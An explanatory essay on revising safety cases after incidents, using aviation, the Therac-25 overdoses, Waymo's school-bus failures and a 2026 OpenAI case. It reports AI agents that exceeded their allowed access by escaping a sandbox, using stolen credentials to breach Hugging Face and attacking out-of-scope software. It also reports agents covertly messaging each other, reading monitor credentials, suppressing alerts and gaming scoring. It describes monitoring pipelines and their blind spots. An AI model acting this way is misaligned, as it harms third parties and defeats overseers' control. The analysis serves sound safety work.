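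The people who could report incidents also differ. United's pilots could tell from a chart that they had nearly hit a mountain, but people who receive bad advice from a chatbot often cannot tell that it is bad, and a criminal who gets past its safeguards has a strong reason not to report it. Transactional immunity would also be a weaker incentive in AI, because it is valuable only where a regulator would otherwise impose a penalty. An employee at an AI company is more likely to fear the employer, and a company to fear lawsuits. NASA's promises protect individuals from the FAA, so similar promises would not remove either fear.

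Telling every pilot about the misleading clearance at Dulles made all of them safer, since no pilot wanted to exploit it. Publishing a jailbreak, by contrast, also helps attackers, so an AI version of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) would have to restrict some of its alerts to developers. Outsiders would then find it harder to see whether anyone had acted on those alerts.

AI developers do have two large advantages, the first of which is their logs. Investigators of the TWA 514 crash had to work from a cockpit recording with unintelligible passages, and could not ask the crew what they had been thinking. The developer of a hosted model often has the entire conversation, and after a repair could rerun it 1,000 times in an afternoon to check whether the harmful answer still appears. It would still have to test other conversations, because the repair may have fixed only the one that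 someone reported.

The second advantage is speed. The MAX took 20 months to return to service, whereas OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days. A developer that can switch off a feature in an hour has less excuse for leaving it on during an investigation than the FAA had for letting the MAX fly. But OpenAI had released that update to everyone in two days, so a new fault can spread as fast as a repair. Frequent updates also make it harder to check whether a repair worked, since a failure may stop because of an unrelated change and return with the next one.

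The greatest difference is in who investigates. The NTSB can examine a wreck, but no public body has a standing right to examine an AI developer's logs after a failure. The developer usually investigates itself or chooses who will. Its position resembles that of Babcock & Wilcox, which knew more than anyone about the Davis-Besse event and had a commercial reason not to alarm its customers. An AI developer can reduce this conflict of interest by agreeing in advance to give an outside investigator access after any incident that meets set criteria, and to let the investigator publish the findings without the developer's approval.

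## AI incidents in 2026 and what was reassessed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on its own computers escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the platform that distributes AI models. Nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident describes what its staff noticed in the two months before the break-in and what they decided each time. The report resembles the inquiry reports on Three Mile Island and the Nimrod, but OpenAI wrote it about its own incident.

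An *agent* is a model that acts on its own through tools such as a command line. These agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents reached the internet through flaws in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. They then got into Hugging Face's servers using login credentials exposed online and flaws in the company's software.

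OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the most that the models could do. Its report describes the controls on the tests, not a safety case, but running the tests safely depended on four claims:

- *Containment*: agents in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) cannot reach the internet or one another.
- *Task*: agents work on the task they were given, by the intended means.
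- *Monitoring*: staff soon find out if an agent goes out of bounds.
- *Response*: staff stop a run that has gone out of bounds, and can do so quickly.

With the safeguards off, the tests relied mostly on containment for safety. Good evidence that the containment was inadequate was therefore a reason to stop them, even if no harm had followed.

### Signals from May to July

The earliest signs came from ordinary tasks. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it could not reach. It tried to break into Artifactory to get onto the internet, but failed. On 12 May another agent left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which created a message board between agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. On 26 May agents got onto the internet through a flaw in Artifactory. Around that time an internal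 team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access.

The same day, in unrelated research that allowed some web access, agents found six exposed Hugging Face credentials and used them to set up a repository and a relay on the company's platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July break-in. It still counts as a separate incident, because agents had used other people's accounts at the same company more than six weeks before the break-in.

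On 26 June agents gave themselves administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a search for open connections across a network. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The alert itself was weak evidence that containment had failed. An agent in a hacking test is supposed to probe networks, so a port sweep is nearly as likely when containment is working as when it has failed. The message board was much stronger evidence, because agents in separate sandboxes should not be able to exchange messages. Stopping would also have caused little disruption, since a week later OpenAI interrupted the same kind of work for about two days.

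That interruption came after the agents' activity crashed Artifactory late on 4 July. Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the service, which OpenAI later dated to 26 June. The responders took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they knew about and rebuilt the service. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again through a different flaw. The rebuild had wiped the message board, but the research model had trained while the board existed, and its agents soon made a new one using folder names.

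| Signal | What OpenAI did | Claims weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: a team sees the message board and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July response did not learn of it | Containment, task |
| 27 June: responders find agents using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network | Let the run continue | Containment, task, response |
| 5 July: responders find that Artifactory is compromised | Fixed the known routes and resumed tests on 7 July | Containment, monitoring |
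| 16 July: Hugging Face discloses a break-in | Asked the next day whether OpenAI's own data was affected | None until OpenAI knew the cause |
| 19 July: an alert about unusual use of credentials | Began stopping the tests that day and found the link to Hugging Face the next | All four |

### Why the leaders did not have the full picture

A team at OpenAI noticed the message board in May, and the responders who investigated the 27 June alert had also seen it by 5 July. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know it existed.

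OpenAI's explanation is that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. This is plausible, because a security team would recognise a hacked server, but agents leaving each other notes would normally interest alignment researchers, who study whether models do what their developers intend. As at Babcock & Wilcox before Three Mile Island, nobody combined what different people knew. If staff had filed all these events under the containment claim, the leaders who approved the restart would have found two earlier entries against that claim.

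OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August, and they differ on how serious the lapse was. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they "should have". The stronger wording is fairer because the people who responded on 27 June already had direct evidence that containment had failed.

OpenAI also worked with METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, which published their own report. That report covers the models' behavior during the incident, so the account of what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June, and why they let the tests continue, comes from OpenAI alone. But in a lawsuit filed on 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI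 over Hugging Face hack*.

### Discovery and shutdown

The agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of them and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

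In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited its security team with discovering the anomalous activity internally. The later report makes this look less impressive. The alert of 19 July concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems, and it came more than 11 days after the agents had regained internet access. Investigators then found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems after 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its part in the break-in only from Hugging Face.

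The response was also slow. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC, about five and a half hours after the 12:03 alert. In that time, agents read 956 secrets such as passwords and keys, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work with the research model's family, but on 29 July they found one more version and shut it down. A developer that claims it can stop a model within hours needs an inventory of where every copy is running.

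### Alignment, sandbox design and rewards

People still disagree about what the incident is evidence of. Bonta dismisses "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and blames a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. On this view, the agents did roughly what OpenAI had set them up to do. OpenAI had told them to attack software, given them tasks that might have no solution, and connected their sandboxes to a service that could reach the internet. OpenAI accepts much of this but also calls the behaviour misaligned.

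There is good evidence that the tasks mattered. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent that had to recreate software without seeing it exploited a flaw to copy the original and received a high score. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during one training run.

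Faulty tasks are only part of the explanation. An agent assigned to fill in a spreadsheet made the first attempt to break into Artifactory, and ordinary users also give models tasks that turn out to be impossible. Many of the agents had the right answer days before the attack, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not raise their scores.

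Some agents also wrote that an action was probably unauthorised and then went ahead. One held off running code on Hugging Face's servers until another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. Other agents read the same board and declined to take part. The environment made bad behaviour much more likely, but this variation suggests that it did not determine what a model would do.

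A safety case can be revised without deciding whether the sandbox or the model was to blame. The flaws in Artifactory count against the containment claim whatever the agents' motives, and the agents' reasoning counts against the task claim however weak the sandbox was. Blame matters more for repairs. A developer that blames only the sandbox will build a stronger one but may put the same model in it, while one that blames only the model may retrain it without fixing the sandbox. OpenAI has worked on both the sandbox and the model.

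### OpenAI's argument from production safeguards

OpenAI argues that the incident is weak evidence about the products it sells, because the agents ran without protections that it uses or recommends for customers: classifiers, instructions and "auto-review", in which another model checks risky actions. When OpenAI later added its production instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to attack nearby systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in preliminary tests. Auto-review also flagged most of the dangerous actions when OpenAI ran it on records of the incident. OpenAI concluded in September that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident.

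This is decent evidence about customers' use of the models, but OpenAI's conclusion now goes further than its tests support. In August OpenAI claimed that the safeguards would have *detected* the incident as unsafe, and by September it claimed that they would have *prevented* it. Detection prevents an attack only if something then stops the agent. OpenAI also improved its monitors with the incident in mind before testing some of them on it, so the results may overstate how well the monitors work.

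A hundredfold reduction may not be enough either. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, about 700 agents took part in the attack. If safeguards cut that number a hundredfold, about seven agents would still misbehave. A single agent found the 14 Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others. The reduction might be larger in practice because fewer agents would be encouraging one another, but nobody has tested that.

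The argument also does not address the original failure. A developer has to test dangerous capabilities with some safeguards off, or it will not know what the model can do. The incident can therefore invalidate the safety case for the developer's own research even if the safety case for the product still holds.

### The pause and the restart

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then considered each kind of work separately before letting it resume. The pause did not depend on the claim that had just failed, unlike the FAA's response to the first 737 MAX crash.

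OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned training run for longer. By then it had a second reason to do so, because on 7 August it had determined that Astra, a model that took no part in the break-in, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the US administration it would delay the model.

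It is unclear how much the incident contributed to the pause. OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and its framework already committed it to pausing development at the Critical level, Fortune (2026) reports. But two weeks later, a spokesperson said Astra was released late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face", according to another Fortune article (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI would have paused training after the same incident if Astra had been less capable.

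The new requirements address the claims that failed. OpenAI now uses stronger sandboxes and separate network controls, so that breaking one part of the containment should not be enough for a model to escape. It was already monitoring models' *chains of thought*, their written reasoning, but mainly in frontier training runs and internal coding, which it had considered the riskiest work. The monitors did not run on the tests behind the break-in. They are now compulsory whenever a model at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above uses tools in reinforcement learning training or in evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers.

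The biggest change for the response claim is that, after the most serious alerts, responders should now pause the activity by default unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes OpenAI's monitoring in stages. Simple detectors screen a model's internal activity, another model reads what they flag, and an investigating agent reconstructs the most suspicious cases. OpenAI also sends on a random 5 per cent of the activity that the detectors pass, which helps to check what they miss. But the most advanced training runs skip the detectors and go straight to the reviewing model, and the sample cannot show what that model misses.

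OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place, but kept some smaller experiments on hold. It had promised to gather more evidence of alignment before proceeding. Its announcement did not specify what result would have kept the largest run on hold, so readers can tell that OpenAI completed a list of changes, but not whether the claims that had failed were now true.

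### The escape of 20 September

Three weeks later, on 20 September, another agent reached the live internet. It was a research model in training, and it used a mistake in the network's DNS settings, which translate web addresses into numerical ones. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California's complaint also alleges that the model contacted an outside chatbot.

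This time the monitoring worked. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that it flagged the September escape within 15 minutes and that a staff member began looking at the alert three minutes later. OpenAI had also replayed the July incident through the new monitors, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The September escape is better evidence that the monitors work than the replay is, because OpenAI had not seen it when it designed them.

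The response claim held up worse, if California's allegations are true. The complaint alleges that nothing stopped the run automatically and that it continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. That would be four times the 30 minutes OpenAI allows for ruling out a false alarm. No court has tested the allegation, and the reviewers may have had a reason to wait. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing when staff received the alert, identified it as real and stopped the run.

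IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI reacted much more strongly than it had to the signals in May and June, although the escape did far less damage than the July break-in. The halt was the right response, because an escape by a new route so soon after OpenAI had rebuilt its defences was evidence against the whole containment claim, not just against one setting.

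### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, during the halt, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document a frontier model's safety before continuing to train it by reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI can soon match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

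A safety case written only for release would not have covered the July tests, because OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved. The guidelines address technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents. Including investigations is sensible because a developer that has to describe past escapes in the safety case for its next training run will find it harder to fix each one in isolation.

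By November OpenAI was describing safety cases as part of its practice. IT之家 reports that the company had introduced a safety-case process that required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and that it accepted slower releases as a result. Outsiders will be able to judge the process when they can read a finished case and check whether its claims are precise enough to be refuted by an event like that of 20 September.

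OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out different protections for research, internal use and public release. For research, it emphasizes containment, and frontier training no longer has access to the live internet. A "Control Room" can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, without relying on each experiment to have its own off switch. That would have helped on 19 July, when responders had to stop many runs. It would not have shortened the alleged delay in September, which came before anyone gave the instruction. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which addresses that delay more directly.

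Internal use is harder to protect, because employees can give models access to the internet and to company messages and code. OpenAI relies more on alignment and live monitoring there. But California's complaint cites an October disclosure by OpenAI that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and switch monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A safety case for internal use would need to show that the monitoring still works when the model it watches interferes with it. In the September escape, the monitoring caught a model that had got past the network controls, but this doesn't show that the monitoring would work despite such interference.

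OpenAI has also agreed to let outsiders examine its models before they are finished. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. The assessors can see training data, source code and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers. This access goes well beyond a review of how models behaved in one incident, and it could provide the first independent support for OpenAI's claims about containment and monitoring.

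### Looking for other escapes

After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anadolu Agency reported in July that there were three such breaches, in misconfigured tests that went back to April. Anthropic evidently relied on a containment claim similar to OpenAI's, and the disclosure gave it a reason to check that claim without an alert of its own. The breaches are also evidence against Anthropic's monitoring, which had apparently missed them for up to three months.

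A search of this kind might have changed OpenAI's decision to resume tests on 7 July. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. If so, agents had already reached other people's systems when responders were treating the Artifactory problem as internal. It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI knew of this access at the time, but it would have been strong evidence that containment had failed well beyond one server.

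OpenAI has since found many more cases. On 28 July it reported a small number in which models had used exposed credentials on other services, none as serious as the Hugging Face break-in. By November, according to the complaint, it had told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Only 27 of these incidents were public when California sued. They were not necessarily all successful attacks, and the count does not show that escapes became more frequent, because OpenAI had been reviewing old records with better monitors.

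*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that California also alleges OpenAI refused to give the attorney general detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI replies that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. Some secrecy is reasonable until a flaw is fixed. But if the complaint's figures are right, about two-thirds of the incidents were not public, so other developers could not search their own records for those failures, as Anthropic searched its records in July.

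## Patching the failure or reopening the argument

In early July 2026, OpenAI blocked the escape routes it knew about and resumed its tests. Within a day, agents had found another way onto the internet. A *symptom patch* is a fix that blocks the observed failure without testing the claim that the failure contradicted. Reopening the argument means checking whether that claim is still true.

The developer of the example model could patch the failure behind the six-week fraud by closing the group's 40 accounts and adding a filter for fake login pages. It could then rerun the group's 12,000 requests and confirm that the filter stops them. Even if all of this worked, the detection claim could remain false, because a group that wrote ransomware in small pieces might still go unnoticed for weeks.

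After any fix, three questions show which kind of response the developer has made:

1. Which claim was wrong?
2. What claim has replaced it?
3. What new evidence supports the replacement?

In the fraud case, the developer might answer that its claim to find serious misuse within days is false when users split up the work. It might replace that claim with a weaker one, that it finds such misuse within two weeks, and support it with a drill in which staff split several unrelated attacks across many accounts. It would then have to check whether the safety case's conclusion still follows from the weaker claim. "The filter had a gap" does not answer the first question, because it describes a fault in the system rather than a false claim.

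A developer could cheat by writing a new claim so narrow that it covers only the repaired fault. The new evidence should therefore come from cases other than the one the developer fixed. Some failures need only a patch, such as a harmful answer that doesn't push the model's rate of harmful answers above the stated one.

### Six overdoses from the Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Tom's Hardware's *Notorious software bug was killing people 40 years ago* lists three deaths. The fullest account, Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), draws on lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

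The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong, because a filter absorbed most of it before it reached the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each kind of treatment. If the strong beam came on with the wrong equipment in place, the patient received a huge dose. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical *interlocks*, devices that keep the beam off unless conditions are safe. AECL left some of these out of the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

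In its March 1983 safety analysis, AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining errors out of the analysis. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion but did not justify the figure. The machine's safety therefore depended on a claim about software that AECL had not examined in the analysis.

| Date | Place | AECL's response |
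|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | Told the hospital's physicist that the fault he suspected was not possible |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | Suspected a faulty switch and redesigned the switch system |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Replied that the machine could not have caused the injury |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Could not reproduce the fault and suggested an electrical problem |
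| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Accepted that there was a software fault after the hospital's physicist reproduced it |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | Proposed a software fix for a second fault |

At Hamilton the machine stopped after five seconds, and its display indicated that it had given no dose. The operator pressed the proceed key, as operators routinely did, and repeated this until the machine suspended the treatment. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a normal treatment.

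AECL could not reproduce the fault, but it suspected one of the three switches that reported the turntable's position. It corrected a real weakness by changing the design so that the computer could still read the position if any one switch failed. AECL then told hospitals that the change had improved the hazard rate by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times, although it admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could only suspect the cause.

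Even if AECL was right about the switch, its 100,000-fold figure could describe only switch failures. If these had made up 90 per cent of the overdose risk, eliminating them would have cut the total risk only tenfold. A 100,000-fold cut was possible only if all other causes combined, including software, made up no more than one part in 100,000 of the original risk.

The figure also made the next warning easier to dismiss. AECL modified the Yakima machine in September 1985, and a patient there developed a striped burn in December. According to Leveson and Turner, the hospital's physicist later wrote that, because of the claimed improvement, the staff had not believed there was an overdose. AECL told the hospital that there had apparently been no similar injuries, even though the company had investigated the one at Hamilton months earlier.

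In the first Tyler accident, the operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electron. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed any correction she finished within that time. But another part of the program responded to the correction and moved the turntable. The patient therefore received a beam set for X-rays through equipment set for electrons.

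AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and found no fault. The hospital put it back into use on 7 April, and four days later the same operator made the same correction with another patient. Both patients died. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault at will. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type fast.

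### The claim that AECL's fixes left untested

On 15 April 1986 AECL told hospitals to remove the key that moved the cursor up the screen and to tape over its contacts. It also wrote a plan of corrections for the FDA. In September it claimed that this plan improved safety "by many orders of magnitude".

A counter error unrelated to fast editing caused the second Yakima overdose in January 1987, while the FDA was still reviewing the plan. The software used the counter to record whether the turntable still needed checking, and zero meant that it was in position. The counter could overflow to zero when the turntable was out of position.

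In a memo of 18 February, which Leveson and Turner quote, an FDA official expected the plan to correct the faults found at Tyler but could not say he was reasonably confident about the safety of the whole system. The FDA had already decided that hardware must prevent the beam from starting with the turntable out of place. At the agency's request, AECL advised hospitals to stop routine treatment, and this advice stayed in force until August.

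The same evidence had been available earlier from the Therac-20, which also had the Tyler fault. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that the machine's fuses blew whenever new students practised on it. After hearing about Tyler, he traced the blown fuses to that fault. The Therac-20's independent circuits kept the beam off, so the fault was only a nuisance. This comparison is the best evidence that the missing hardware mattered more than any particular software fault.

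AECL had also heard this advice before most of the accidents. In September 1985 a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a check on the turntable that did not depend on the computer, and Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November, but AECL did not install it then. Such a check would probably have prevented the second Yakima overdose. It might not have prevented the Tyler overdoses, where the turntable was in the position the operator had asked for but the beam was wrong.

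AECL's final plan, in July 1987, included the turntable check and a separate circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. A new safety analysis covered the software and found four potentially hazardous subsystems that the previous version of the plan had missed. Ed Miller of the FDA wrote that the agency could not be certain all software faults were gone, but was confident that the new features would prevent catastrophe.

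AECL could now have answered all three questions. The false claim was that software alone would keep the beam safe. AECL replaced it with the claim that a software error would not cause a massive overdose, because independent hardware would stop the beam. The new hardware and the wider analysis supported the new claim. The evidence about the software was still weak. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, questions how anyone could call parts of such complex code "straightforward". At one point AECL's test results appeared to show that the fix for the editing fault had failed, and the company explained that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly.

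### Waymo and school buses

On 22 September 2025 one of Waymo's driverless taxis in Atlanta did not stay stopped for a school bus that was flashing its red lights. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an investigation in October. On 5 November Waymo assured the school district in Austin, Texas, in a letter that it had updated its software. The district then reported 19 violations, five of which happened after the letter, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

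Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports that on 20 November the district asked Waymo to stop driving between 5:20 and 9:30 in the morning and between 3 and 7 in the afternoon. This would have been a good interim measure because it did not depend on the software fix. Waymo declined, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The company announced a recall on 5 December but said its recent fixes were sufficient. Another Waymo vehicle had passed a bus on 1 December, and an Austin school official told Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* that the changes had not resolved the problem.

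The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. By late January the district had documented 23 violations, and the NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January, according to Education Week (2026).

One of those violations shows how a software fix can be too narrow. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that on 12 January a Waymo vehicle stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The report does not yet give a probable cause. The safety claim has to cover the software and the remote staff together, because a car that stops for every school bus can still drive past one if a remote assistant gives it a wrong answer.

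In November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query* covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether a recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix in November 2025. The query is not a finding that the fix failed.

There can be more incidents after a fix than before simply because the later period was longer or involved more driving. The Austin school district's counts suggest some improvement, from 19 violations in roughly 13 weeks of term before its November letter to four in roughly six weeks afterwards. If the rate had not changed, the chance of four or fewer of the 23 violations falling in the later period would have been about one in ten. The fix may have helped, but a lower rate would not justify telling a school district that the problem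 was solved.

Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. At the winter rate, Austin alone would have recorded about 13 more violations in the roughly 20 weeks of term that followed. A clean record is therefore fairly strong evidence that the improvements worked, provided the buses' cameras kept recording, Waymo kept driving past them, and police issued citations for what the cameras showed. NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Finding the cause could identify the false claim, but NHTSA only began looking for it a year after the fix.

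### Tests built from an incident

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test to see whether its newer model would do the same. It took the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in which an agent must break into a target to obtain a hidden piece of text, and planted a second copy of the text on nearby infrastructure. The agent should leave that copy alone, even after failing the real task many times.

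OpenAI announced on 1 September that GPT-5.6 Sol went after these out-of-scope targets in 56 per cent of tests and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives Sol's figure as 55.4 per cent. Both models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products.

The result is good evidence that Astra is less likely than Sol to cheat in this way under these conditions. Astra solved only 1.3 per cent of the tasks legitimately, so in nearly every run it failed the task and still left the planted copy alone. OpenAI says it did not build training environments to match the test, although it did penalise cheating on other tasks. If so, what Astra learned from those tasks carried over to an unfamiliar situation.

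Zero attacks in a test does not rule out a low rate, and in July one agent's discovery was enough to help the others.

A bigger problem is that a test modelled on one failure keeps many of its incidental features. OpenAI's test uses the same set of tasks as the July incident, and its planted target includes a package server, as did the July route out of the sandbox. A related failure might involve a different target or an ordinary office task. Developers can pass such a test with the same score whether they have fixed the general problem or only this version of it.

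The UK AI Security Institute tested for a failure related to the one in July. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent), Astra attacked open-source software outside the scope of the challenge. In some runs it created fake identities to win the trust of the software's developers. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, Astra attacked out-of-scope software in two of 500 runs.

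OpenAI had claimed that Astra was far more likely than Sol to respect explicit restrictions and to stay within its authorised scope. The institute did not report a matching figure for Sol, so its result does not refute that comparison. The result shows that Astra can reliably follow a stated rule but is much less reliable when the rule is only implied. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute does not know how much this affected Astra's actions. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the 12 per cent figure is weak evidence of how it would act on real systems.

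OpenAI's other tests also gave mixed results. When Astra met warnings such as "access denied", it looked for a way around them in 19 per cent of runs, compared with 64 per cent for Sol. On 54,218 simulated coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. But Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials, which is worrying because the July agents broke into Hugging Face partly with credentials they had found.

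A model may also behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in about half of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence either way. In OpenAI's incident-based test, Astra's written reasoning was often about how the task worked, mostly whether it was deliberately impossible. OpenAI's card advises treating results like these much like results on questions the model saw in training. The card also reports that Astra is less likely than earlier models to put incriminating information in its reasoning, so a lack of written suspicion is now weaker evidence that the model didn't suspect a test.

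On 9 September, six days after Astra's release, OpenAI revised the alignment section of the card. It now acknowledges that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should weigh it alongside the remaining failures, the model's awareness of tests and the limits of monitoring. It also describes the incident-based test as limited evidence about other tasks, because the test covers only two planted services during unusually hard challenges. OpenAI kept its conclusion that Astra is better aligned than Sol, but because the zero result now supports a narrower claim, that conclusion depends on tests in which Astra sometimes failed.

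A developer can learn more from an incident by starting with the claim it contradicted. To test OpenAI's claim that agents work on their task by the intended means, testers could vary the type of task, the target, the number of agents and whether anyone has stated the rule. Two options for each give 16 combinations, and a reconstruction of the incident covers only one. The developer should withhold some of the others from the people who design the fix and run them only when the fix is finished.

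### Patching first, with a date for the review

There is a good case for patching immediately. Suppose a fault harms ten people a day, a full review takes 60 days, and a patch that takes one day to install prevents 80 per cent of the harm. Patching on the first day rather than after the review would spare about 470 people. A patch can also work before anyone understands the cause. AECL's instruction to remove a key took effect four days after the second Tyler accident and cost almost nothing, whereas its full set of corrections took more than two years.

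Stopping the system during a review can do harm too. The Tyler hospital had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 before the first accident there. Leveson and Turner acknowledge that there is no simple answer to when a regulator should forbid a device that also saves lives.

These are reasons to patch first, but a patch may not be enough. Once the visible harm stops, a review becomes harder to justify to managers, and people may treat each week without an incident as proof that the patch worked. The Therac-25 overdoses came about four months apart on average. If they were random and a fix did nothing, there would still be about a 37 per cent chance of going four months without another overdose. It would take about a year without one to be 95 per cent confident that the rate had fallen.

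The developer should therefore treat the patch as an interim measure and, on the day it is installed, record which claim is in doubt, who will reassess it and by when. Until the claim is reassessed, the safety case should not cite the patch as evidence for it. In the record, the developer should also explain to the people who rely on the patch what the danger is. The FDA rejected AECL's letter about the key partly because it described neither the defect nor the hazard, so hospitals could not judge how urgent the instruction was.

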